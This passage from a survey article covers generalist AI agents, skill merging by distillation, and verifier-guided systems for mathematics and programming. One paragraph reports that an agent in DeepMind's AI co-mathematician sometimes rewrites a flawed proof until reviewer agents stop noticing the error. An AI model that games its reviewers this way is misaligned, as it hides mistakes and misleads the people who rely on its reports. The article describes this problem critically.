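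*PathNet* (2017) describes a stricter kind of protection. An evolutionary search chooses which modules of a network to use for a task, and training changes only the weights in those modules. The system then freezes those weights, so later tasks can use but not overwrite them. The paper demonstrates this only in a fairly small network.

### Gato

DeepMind put far more varied skills into one network with Gato, introduced in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022). Gato could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm, using the same weights for every task. It is a transformer, the network design behind most language models, and has about 1.2 billion weights.

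Gato turns everything into one sequence of tokens, the small units that a language model reads and writes. Text becomes pieces of words, each with a number from 0 to 31,999. Images become squares of 16 × 16 pixels. Joystick moves become whole numbers, and continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint, fall into one of 1,024 intervals. A game of Breakout is then a sequence made of a screen, a move, the next screen, the next move and so on, and Gato can predict the next move much as a language model predicts the next word. Its loss is

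L = −Σ m log p(s | all earlier tokens)

where s is a token, p is the probability Gato gave it, and m is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. If the recorded player moved left and Gato had given that move a probability of 0.25, the loss for the token is about 1.39. At a probability of 0.9, it would be only 0.11. Because m is 0 for images, Gato doesn't learn to predict what the next screen will look like. It therefore has no trained world model to plan with.

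Most of the training data came from specialist agents. The team recorded a reinforcement learning agent as it learned each simulated task, and found that it helped to keep only the attempts that earned at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score. The 604 tasks appear to consist of 596 control tasks and eight collections of text or images. Of these, 254 take place in DeepMind Lab, the 3D environment that Distral also used, so the training was less varied than it sounds. The team usually began Gato's input with part of a successful attempt to show it which task to do.

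Gato reached at least half of the specialist's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play counts as 0. It matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games. With a real robot arm, it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as well as an earlier system trained only for that task. Reed and colleagues describe its replies in conversation as often superficial or factually wrong.

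DeepMind also trained a network of the same size as Gato on only 51 Atari games. It reached human level on 44 of them, compared with Gato's 23. The team takes this as a sign that a larger Gato would do better, and Gato's scores did rise steadily across the three sizes they tested. But Atari games made up only about a fifth of Gato's training data, so the gap could come from too few weights, too little Atari data or interference from other tasks, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

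On the remaining seven games, the specialists that supplied the data were also below human level. Gato combined the specialists' behaviour but not their methods of learning. A DQN can discover better moves on its own, whereas Gato, as trained, could only copy moves that another agent had already found, so a specialist or a human had to master each new skill first. Reed and colleagues note that the same network could in principle be trained by reinforcement learning, but they did not do so.

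### Gato's skills on new tasks

To measure transfer, the team used a smaller version of Gato, with 364 million weights. They removed four tasks from the training data, then trained the model briefly on a limited number of demonstrations of each, and compared different kinds of earlier training.

| New task | Most useful earlier training | Effect of earlier training on text and images alone |
|---|---|---|
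| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All data | None |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot | All data, by a smaller margin | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D environment | Data from the same environment was enough | Helpful |
| Boxing on the Atari | None | No benefit |

The pattern is fairly easy to explain. The 3D environment looks enough like a photograph for training on image captions to help, while the pole and the simulated robot involve no images. For Boxing, a network with random weights seemed to learn better than any of the trained ones, even the one trained on other Atari games. Reed and colleagues attribute this to the game's unusual appearance. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) says in a discussion of Gato that the approach depends on patterns in the data that carry over between tasks.

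Transfer was much stronger on the real robot. All of Gato's earlier stacking data showed a red block going on a blue one. The team recorded 500 demonstrations of a blue block going on a green one, which took under three hours, and added some simulated demonstrations. After training on these, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on the blue-on-green data succeeded in one attempt out of 200.

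In all these tests, learning a new task meant changing the weights. The team would have preferred to show Gato a demonstration and have it copy the task at once, as language models can often do. But Gato could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, which sometimes covered just a few moments of play, and early tests with demonstrations of new tasks brought no significant improvement. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a later DeepMind robot agent that needed less human help. It trained on a few human demonstrations of a new task and then practised alone to collect more data. Its tasks were limited to moving objects on a table, where a picture of the final state is enough to tell whether the agent succeeded.

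### "The Game is Over"

In May 2022, Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, replied on Twitter to an opinion article sceptical of Gato. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote, adding that solving the problems of scale would deliver AGI. Gary Marcus answered in an essay that scaling had not stopped large networks from making basic and unpredictable errors, and that faith in it was crowding out other ideas. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the field still lacked some fundamental concepts and that nobody knew how many.

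De Freitas's claim was more complicated than the slogan, because his list of remaining problems included better memory and more kinds of data, as well as larger, faster and more efficient models. If better memory counts as a new technique, his position was closer to the middle claim, that existing techniques need one or two additions, than to the strong claim.

Gato was weak evidence for either. Larger versions did better on tasks they had practised, but the network had not practised Boxing, where it failed, and the paper doesn't report whether size helped there. Larger versions did help the robot adapt to new block shapes with fewer demonstrations. The paper's conclusion is also more modest than the tweet, predicting that scaling the approach could produce "a useful general-purpose agent".

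Engineering has since overcome some of the obstacles. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on language models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes training with up to a million tokens of context, about a thousand times Gato's limit. De Freitas deserves some credit for treating memory as a problem of scale. The dispute remains open, though, because LeCun and Marcus were arguing about concepts that a longer memory might not supply.

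### Practice at adapting

Another group at DeepMind tried to train a general agent without copying specialists. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a program that generates an enormous variety of 3D worlds and multiplayer games. Agents learned by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations. Each new generation began by distilling the best agent of the last one, then improved through its own practice. The final agents scored at least some points in nearly all the games that researchers had held back from training, apart from a few that were impossible even for people.

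*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, a follow-up from 2023, introduced AdA, which tries the same unfamiliar task several times in a row. Its weights stay fixed during these attempts, but a memory carries information from one to the next. AdA was trained on a huge range of tasks, where it earned more reward by experimenting early and then using what worked. With more attempts, it improved on over 80% of the test tasks. On 30 new hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly per attempt as human players did.

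AdA's ability to work out the rules of a new game is closer to what people usually mean by learning a new skill than Gato's imitation is. AdA also combined existing techniques, including reinforcement learning, a transformer with memory, distillation and automatic selection of practice tasks. But all its tasks took place in one kind of simulated world, with the same physics and controls. Gato covered text, photographs, Atari and robots, but usually needed more training for anything new. Neither result shows that one system can both handle such different kinds of task and learn new ones without more training.

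### Merging specialist language models

Companies that make language models have run into the same conflicts between skills. After a model learns to predict text, they improve it with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Improving one skill this way can damage others. Xiaomi calls this a "see-saw" effect in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

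Xiaomi's answer was multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a descendant of the method that Rusu and colleagues used on Atari. The company started with one general model and trained copies of it separately, by reinforcement learning, on areas such as coding, web search, mathematics and safety. It then merged these specialists into a student. The student answers a problem, and the specialist in that area rates every token of the answer:

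A = log(p_teacher / p_student) + αA_outcome

where p_teacher and p_student are the probabilities the two models give to the token the student chose. A_outcome is higher when the whole answer was good, and α sets how much that counts. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.2. If the specialist gives it 0.4, the first term is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.05, the term is about −1.39, and training makes it less likely.

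"On-policy" means that the student writes the answers it learns from. In the Atari work, the teachers played the games that the student learned from. A student that only reads expert solutions may never see how to recover from its own mistakes, because an expert doesn't make them. With on-policy training, if the student makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, it learns how the specialist would continue from there.

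Other companies have adopted the method with different details. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained an earlier model by reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and compared their probabilities for every possible next token. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists using only the probability of the token the student chose, with no grades for the finished answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two specialists, one trained for reasoning and using tools, the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

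### Students and their teachers

Xiaomi published scores for the student before and after the merger. These are the seven tests on which its best teacher was a separate specialist:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
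| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (using tools for customers) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student beat its best teacher on five of the seven tests, but by less than a point on four of those five. Without margins of error, it is safer to say that it roughly equalled its teachers on most tests. On BrowseComp, it closed only about a third of the gap with its teacher. On five other tests, the best teacher was the student's own earlier version, and the results ranged from a gain of 4.1 points on difficult questions to a loss of 3.9 in creative writing. Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every area is therefore too strong.

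Small wins over a teacher also don't prove that the skills helped each other. The wins could come from the grades for finished answers, which let the student learn things its teacher doesn't know. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) gives this as the purpose of such grades in MiMo-V2.5, a later model. However, Xiaomi has more direct evidence of transfer. It reports that reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved a model's results in mathematics and general reasoning.

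*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with Qwen3.5 language models of three sizes. The merged student did not beat a student taught only by the best single specialist, and it gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. The instruction-following specialist's ratings varied several times as much as the mathematics specialist's, so they dominated the student's updates. On Atari, distillation had removed the problem of different reward scales, but here a similar imbalance appeared in the teachers' feedback.

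A teacher can also be too different from its student. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures how often the two favour the same candidates for the next token, and notes that low overlap makes it harder for the student to learn from the teacher. This is one reason companies usually make all the specialists from copies of one model. But a student can differ from its teacher and still be just as good, as *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) points out. Its method checks the answers of both and gives teachers more influence in areas where the student is still behind.

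### Adding the changes in weights

If the specialists started as copies of the same model, it is also possible to merge their weights directly:

θ_merged = θ₀ + s[(θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀) + …]

where θ₀ is the original model's weights, θ₁ and θ₂ are those of the specialists, and s controls the size of the change. With s at 1, if training in mathematics raised a weight from 1.0 to 1.3 and training in coding lowered it to 0.9, the merged weight is 1.2. This takes almost no computing, but the calculation ignores which inputs each weight affects, so one specialist's change can cancel another's.

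*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the changes from a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist produced a 7-billion-weight model that scored lower on AIME 2025 than the mathematics specialist. The paper also gives a better formula for combining the changes, which uses statistics gathered from sample answers. On the 7-billion-weight model Olmo 3, this formula preserved most of each specialist's gains without further training, and the merged model was more accurate on average than either specialist. But an average over mathematics and coding favours a model that can do both, so this doesn't show that the merged model was better than each specialist at its own subject.

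*SMOPD* (2026) cites earlier work in which multi-teacher distillation merged skills more effectively than adding weights or training on one area after another. Distillation can also be combined with adding weights. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* first adds up the specialists' weight changes to give the student a better start, then improves the student with distillation. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) does something similar with five specialists that handle both images and text.

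### Training on everything at once

Separate specialists may not always be necessary. For MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi trained on coding, office work, visual tasks and cybersecurity in a single run of reinforcement learning. Each step used 1,568 problems with 16 attempts at each, and software kept the mixture of tasks steady. The larger model's score on DeepSWE, a programming test, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and its scores in the other areas also rose. The run cost $2.6 million. Xiaomi still uses a form of multi-teacher distillation to broaden the model's abilities, but much of the combining of skills now happens in joint training.

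This is the approach that failed on ten Atari games in 2015. The language model had far more weights and much larger batches of data, but it also started with broad knowledge from predicting text, images and sound. The Atari networks started from random weights and had to learn to see while learning to play. Broad early training probably explains much of the difference, though no experiment here isolates its effect. If so, overcoming the earlier failure did not require a fundamentally new way to merge skills, which gives the strong claim some support. But people still chose which skills to include and built the tasks and graders for each, and none of these mergers shows a model working out for itself what it needs to learn next.

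## Language models joined to search and automatic checking

In several of DeepMind's systems for mathematics and programming, a language model proposes a proof or a program, and a verifier automatically checks whether it is correct or measures how good it is. The result then guides a search, further training, or both.

Generating many attempts and checking each one can make up for a weak language model, but only if the verifier is reliable. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 3,000 independent attempts, there is about a 95% chance that at least one is correct, and a perfect verifier will pick it out. But if the verifier wrongly accepts 1 in 100 bad proofs, it will accept about ten bad proofs for every good one.

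### AlphaProof

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. DeepMind announced the system in July 2024 and published its methods in *Nature* in November 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's loop of search and learning.

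Mathematicians have written far less in Lean than in ordinary language, so the team first had to create practice problems. They trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof trained on 80 million formal statements, so each problem probably had many versions. AlphaProof had to find the proofs itself. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful practice, because it was still a statement to prove or disprove.

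A proof in Lean is built from steps called tactics. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on an explanation by Julian Schrittwieser, who also worked on MuZero, compares the search to a game in which each position is an unfinished proof and each move is a tactic. Unlike a move in Go, a tactic can split the proof into parts. To prove a formula for every whole number by induction, for example, AlphaProof must prove it for 0 and prove that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The proof needs both parts, so the search scores the split by its hardest part. If the two parts rate 0.9 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the whole proof rates 0.3.

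When Lean accepts a proof, training makes the language model more likely to produce similar steps, so later searches can solve harder problems. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems this way in the weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. It generated variations on the contest problems, tried to prove them, and learned from the proofs it found until it could solve the original. Rute (2024), on a forum for Lean users, relayed examples from an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind. AlphaProof might first try to prove a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. The proof of an easier version may contain a step that the full proof also needs.

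AlphaProof changed its weights to suit a particular problem, unlike AlphaGo, whose weights stayed fixed during a match. This is closer to how a person learns while working on something hard. But the process was slow and worked only because Lean could also check the practice proofs.

### AlphaGeometry 2

For plane geometry, DeepMind used a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, which joins a language model to a symbolic engine. The engine is a program that applies fixed rules of deduction to a diagram until it can derive nothing more. Its deductions are reliable, but it works only with points already in the diagram. Many hard problems need an extra point or line, which the language model suggests. In the geometry problem at the 2024 Olympiad, the language model added a point whose lines to two corners of the triangle met at a right angle. This created several pairs of similar triangles, which the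 engine used to complete the proof.

The engine also makes the training data. It starts with a random diagram, derives every fact it can, and works backwards from each fact to find which points the proof needs. Points that the proof needs but the statement doesn't mention become examples of useful additions. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of about 300 million theorems made this way, without starting from any human problems.

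AlphaGeometry 2 runs several searches in parallel on each problem. Each search adds points, runs the engine, and writes any facts it proves to a shared database, so a failed attempt in one search can help another. Unlike in the first AlphaGeometry, the language model also receives the facts that the engine has already derived.

The team tested AlphaGeometry 2 on all 45 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiads of 2000 to 2024, splitting some of them to make a set of 50. An older set of 30 contains only problems that the first AlphaGeometry could express.

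| System | Solved out of 50 | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2's symbolic engine alone | 16 | 15 |
| First AlphaGeometry | 27 | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 in the first version's setup | 38 | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, full system | 42 | 30 |
| Average human gold medallist | 40.9 | 25.9 |

The engine alone solved 16 problems, so the other 26 depended on the language model and the search. When the language model could make only its most likely suggestion, it solved two of 26 problems that required extra points. With 32 varied suggestions but no search tree, it solved nine. Some of the improvement over the first AlphaGeometry came from more ordinary engineering, including an engine over 300 times faster and a richer formal language that could express 88% of the Olympiad problems instead of 66%.

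Other researchers have questioned how much the first AlphaGeometry owed to its language model. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, built a purely symbolic system around an old algebraic technique. It solved 21 of the 30 problems, only four fewer than AlphaGeometry, and adding the technique to AlphaGeometry raised AlphaGeometry's total from 25 to 27. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random was enough to solve 25, the same number as AlphaGeometry. A good symbolic engine can apparently solve many problems even when most of the suggested points are poor. AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30, so better suggestions probably still help with the hardest problems, but comparing AlphaGeometry only with its own engine exaggerates how much the language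 model contributes.

Chervonyi and colleagues also tried two general reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and a version of Gemini. Neither solved any of the 50 problems.

### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. However, people had translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

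A year later, DeepMind entered an advanced version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before answering. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) compares the two results.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 |
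| Problems solved out of 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Form of the problems | Formal statements translated by people | The official text |
| Form of the proofs | Formal language | Natural language |
| Time | Minutes to three days | Within the contest limit of 4.5 hours |

So a general model took over the specialists' work in this contest, though it was not the ordinary version of Gemini. Luong and Lockhart say the team trained it further with reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and gave it a collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints on Olympiad problems. They do not say how the training graded proofs written in natural language, how much computing the contest required, or whether AlphaProof supplied any of the data. The Olympiad's coordinators confirmed that the answers were correct but did not examine the model or how it worked.

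Hassabis credits AlphaProof with laying the foundation for DeepMind's most capable general models, but gives no details. In its 2024 announcement, Google DeepMind reported that it was already testing a natural-language system built on Gemini on the same Olympiad problems, with promising results. That project may have contributed as much to Deep Think as AlphaProof did.

*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that an advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached that level in September 2025, and describes the result as building directly on the Olympiad work. According to Breuer (2025), the model solved one problem that no university team could solve. This is some evidence of transfer from mathematics to programming, though the two subjects are similar in that computers can check the answers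 in both.

DeepMind also built a research agent, Aletheia, on Deep Think. In December 2025, DeepMind reported that Aletheia had solved four Erdős problems by itself. These come from a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of them still open. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes how another system later converted one of the solutions into Lean, so that a computer could check it.

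Google still offers its specialized systems. It gives the institutes in its AI for Math Initiative access to Deep Think, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve, according to Google's *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative*.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better computer programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator that scores programs. A language model reads some of the better programs found so far and proposes changes. The evaluator runs the new versions, and the best go into an archive for the model to build on. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

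If the archive kept only the highest-scoring programs, it might fill up with near copies of one. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve also keeps the programs varied, using properties such as length and complexity. For example, it could keep the best short program even if a longer one scores higher, because the short one may be easier to improve.

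AlphaEvolve does not change its language model's weights, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out. All of AlphaEvolve's progress is in its archive, so after a successful run the language model is no better at the next problem. AlphaProof, by contrast, becomes a better prover with practice.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. Computers do this constantly, and mathematicians look for methods that need fewer multiplications. For two 4 × 4 grids, the method taught in school needs 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers. If a program applies the new method to smaller and smaller blocks of a large n × n grid, the work grows as about n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for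 Strassen's method. Mathematicians already knew methods with much lower exponents, but those save work only on grids far too large to use in practice.

AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for these methods, rather than writing them directly. For example, it changed how the program adjusts its numbers. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the team tested 54 combinations of grid sizes, and AlphaEvolve beat the best known result for 14 of them and matched it for 38. To multiply a 3 × 4 grid by a 4 × 7 grid, it reduced the number of multiplications from 66 to 63.

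*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve a theoretical bound on the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication. The evaluator took about five hours to run each candidate program on one graphics processor. Small rounding errors could make a false bound look valid, so the researchers then checked the result separately using exact fractions. Other teams have used AlphaEvolve to speed up encryption on Google's chips and to prove that some problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem, are hard to solve even approximately.

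In all these cases, people had to turn the problem into a score, which can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A program that satisfies the evaluator may still not be what the researcher wanted, and researchers often find out what the evaluator is missing only by looking at such a program.

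### Fewer parts around a better model

In May 2026 DeepMind combined several of these methods in AlphaProof Nexus. The system attempted 353 open Erdős problems and solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* reports a typical cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

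The researchers compared four versions of the system. In the simplest, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes part of a proof, Lean reports any errors, and Gemini tries again. Another version can also use AlphaProof to fill gaps in the proof. A third keeps an archive of partial proofs, as AlphaEvolve does with programs, and uses a smaller Gemini model to rank them. The full version has all these features and was the first to solve the nine problems. The simplest version, which has neither AlphaProof nor the archive, also proved all nine when the team tried it afterwards, but it cost more on the hardest ones, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*.

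The team ran this comparison on problems it already knew the full version could solve, so the results do not show what the simple version would have cost on the whole set. Most of that cost would have come from the 344 problems the full version failed to solve.

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested simple loops more thoroughly. Their system lets a general language model edit a proof in Lean and returns the errors after every edit. When an attempt fails, the system has the model summarise what it has learned and continue from that summary. The model gets no instructions on how to divide up the problem or which ideas to search.

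On 100 research statements with known solutions, AlphaProof proved 50. h1 matched this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model, at an estimated cost of less than $0.30 per problem. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved 78. On five open Erdős problems, h1 also did better for its cost than the full AlphaProof Nexus. This comparison is the most useful because both systems used the same language model, so a better model can't explain the result.

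The loop still needed careful design. On 100 competition problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in another simple loop, but better in h1 with the same budget. Moalla and colleagues attribute this to more efficient use of tools and stored context.

As language models improved, they took over much of the work that AlphaProof's tree search and specialised training had done, but Lean still checked the proofs. Google's and Meta's results both support combining a language model with an exact verifier, but give less support to the idea that progress requires increasingly elaborate combinations. AlphaGo's successors had also dropped components as their networks improved.

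### The AI co-mathematician and FrontierMath

In DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a coordinating agent discusses a problem with a mathematician and then assigns tasks to other agents, which search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. The system does not use Lean. Reviewer agents look for mistakes, and an agent cannot mark its report as finished until every reviewer approves it. All the agents use standard Gemini models, including Deep Think, with no special training. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes the system mainly as a tool for mathematicians.

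In one test, the mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the system an open problem in group theory. It produced a proof, but one of its own reviewers found a gap and rejected it. Lackenby read the rejected proof, thought its strategy was very clever, and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof. The reviewer was right to reject the first version, but Lackenby could repair it only because the system showed him the proof as well as the verdict.

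The system also took Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI. According to a contributor's account in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), AI systems scored about 2% when the test began in late 2024. They improved so quickly that Epoch added Tier 4, which has 50 problems meant to resemble short research projects.

In May 2026 the AI co-mathematician solved 23 (48%) of the 48 Tier 4 problems that were not public. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind most of its agents, had scored 19%. Epoch entered the problems itself, so DeepMind's researchers could not see them. The co-mathematician solved three problems that no earlier system had solved and missed two that others had solved. But it had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on how much text it could generate, whereas Epoch's usual setup strictly limits text. Some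 of the 29-point gain may therefore come from extra computing rather than from how the agents worked together.

Four months later, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra had passed it. QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the model had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its problems are now so easy for the best systems that scores no longer distinguish between them.

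The two scores are hard to compare. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) explains that Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected tier has only 43 problems. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and each error made the official answer wrong, even a perfect system would have scored only about 58% on the original. Many of the errors were probably less serious, but 48% may still have been closer to the maximum than it looked. FrontierMath keeps the answers hidden until the end, so the results do show that neither system needed a verifier's feedback to do well. The test still depends on questions with one definite answer, which are unusual even in mathematical research.

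### Work that a computer cannot check

An exact verifier can only check the statement it receives. Moalla and colleagues found several well-known conjectures that people had translated wrongly into Lean, including the Poincaré conjecture, whose formal version lacked a necessary condition. The h1 system disproved these formal statements, and Lean correctly accepted the disproofs, but they had no bearing on the real conjectures. Somebody still has to check that a formal statement matches the intended one, and for a new theory that may be as hard as checking a proof.

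Exact checking also doesn't make hard problems easy. AlphaProof Nexus solved 2.5% of the Erdős problems it tried, mostly in areas where Lean's library of known results is already extensive. The mathematician Terence Tao has put AI's success rate on Erdős problems at 1–2%, according to The Decoder. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that one such count, 13 results from 700 problems, mixes new solutions with old ones found in the literature.

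An exact verifier such as Lean would reject a false proof however many times it was rewritten. Where no exact verifier is available, developers can use other language models as judges. Zheng and colleagues write that an agent that cannot repair a flawed argument may keep rewriting it until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw. They say this is fairly rare but worse than an ordinary mistake, because each round of review makes the error harder to find, including for people.

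Human experts are more reliable judges, but they are slow. First Proof, an initiative led by mathematicians, tested four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems in 2026. About 30 referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the best system, ProofCouncil, solved six. This is good evidence that AI systems can write research-level proofs that satisfy experts. But grading at most 40 answers took about 30 people, while training AlphaProof required verdicts on millions of problems.

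A model may need a verifier only while it learns. Deep Think wrote its Olympiad proofs in natural language, and Xiaomi found that reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved a model's general reasoning. It is plausible that skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other work. If they do, the shortage of verifiers matters less, which would be a strong argument that no new technique is needed. However, the Olympiad, the programming contest, FrontierMath and First Proof all test mathematics or code, so they don't measure whether the same training makes a model better at judging a legal argument or planning a company's next five years.

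Hassabis offers a more distant example, DeepMind's AI co-scientist, in which several agents debate scientific hypotheses using ideas about search and reasoning from AlphaGo. In a study at Imperial College London, it arrived at the same hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers had spent years developing and testing. This is impressive, but it is a single case, and the researchers' experiments, not the agents' debate, showed that the hypothesis was right. Any new hypothesis from the system would have to wait for similar experiments to establish whether it was correct.

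## General models joined to world models, tools and other agents

In the simplest version of AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini did nearly all the work and Lean only checked it. Google DeepMind has built several other systems around Gemini. Their other parts supply what a model trained mostly on text, pictures and video lacks, such as somewhere to practise, control of a robot's hands, or an accurate prediction of a protein's shape.

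### Genie 3

Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, is a world model in the strict sense. The user types a description, such as a narrow canyon in Iceland with a river at the bottom, or supplies a starting picture. Genie 3 produces the view from inside that world at 24 frames per second and updates it as the user moves. The user can also type a change, such as different weather or a new character.

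Genie 3 creates each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the user's latest action (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). It has no separate 3D map. If the user looks away from a tree and turns back a minute later, the model has to redraw the tree from about 1,440 frames of history. It can usually do this, but its visual memory goes back only about a minute. Small errors also tend to build up from frame to frame, and its worlds stay consistent for only a few minutes. Agents can take only a limited range of actions in these worlds, and the model cannot yet accurately simulate several characters interacting.

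Genie 3 predicts images but not rewards or good moves, whereas MuZero's learned model did the opposite. Genie 3 receives no information about the goal of an agent in its world, so something else has to set that goal and judge whether the agent reached it.

### SIMA 2

SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025) is an agent that follows instructions such as "craft a stone axe" in 3D video games. The original SIMA, from 2024, learned over 600 short skills but understood only the vocabulary in its game recordings. The new version is Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, with extra training.

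The agent receives the screen image, the instruction, and its own recent reasoning and replies. It writes text in a fixed format, which ordinary software converts into key presses and mouse movements. Like Gato, it handles words and actions in one sequence, but it starts with Gemini's general knowledge. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it first wrote that this meant the red house down the street, then walked there.

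The team trained it on recordings of people playing. In some of these, one person gave instructions and another carried them out. The recordings didn't include the players' thoughts, so the team used the larger Gemini Pro to write suitable reasoning and dialogue for a small set of recordings. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check, for example by reading a message on the screen.

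Without this training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, even after the team worked hard on the prompts. Gemini's knowledge of the world from text and pictures therefore gave it almost no ability to act in a game.

SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in games it was trained on, compared with 31% for the original SIMA and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The people had experience with the games but often ran out of time, because some tasks allowed only three seconds. Compared with people, SIMA 2 did worst at tasks such as combat and gathering resources.

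The team also tested both agents on two games that neither had trained on. SIMA 2 beat the original by more than 10 percentage points in each. Of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, SIMA 2 completed at least some attempts at 26, while the original managed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. People new to the games succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA, a Viking survival game. The team describes SIMA 2 as approaching this level.

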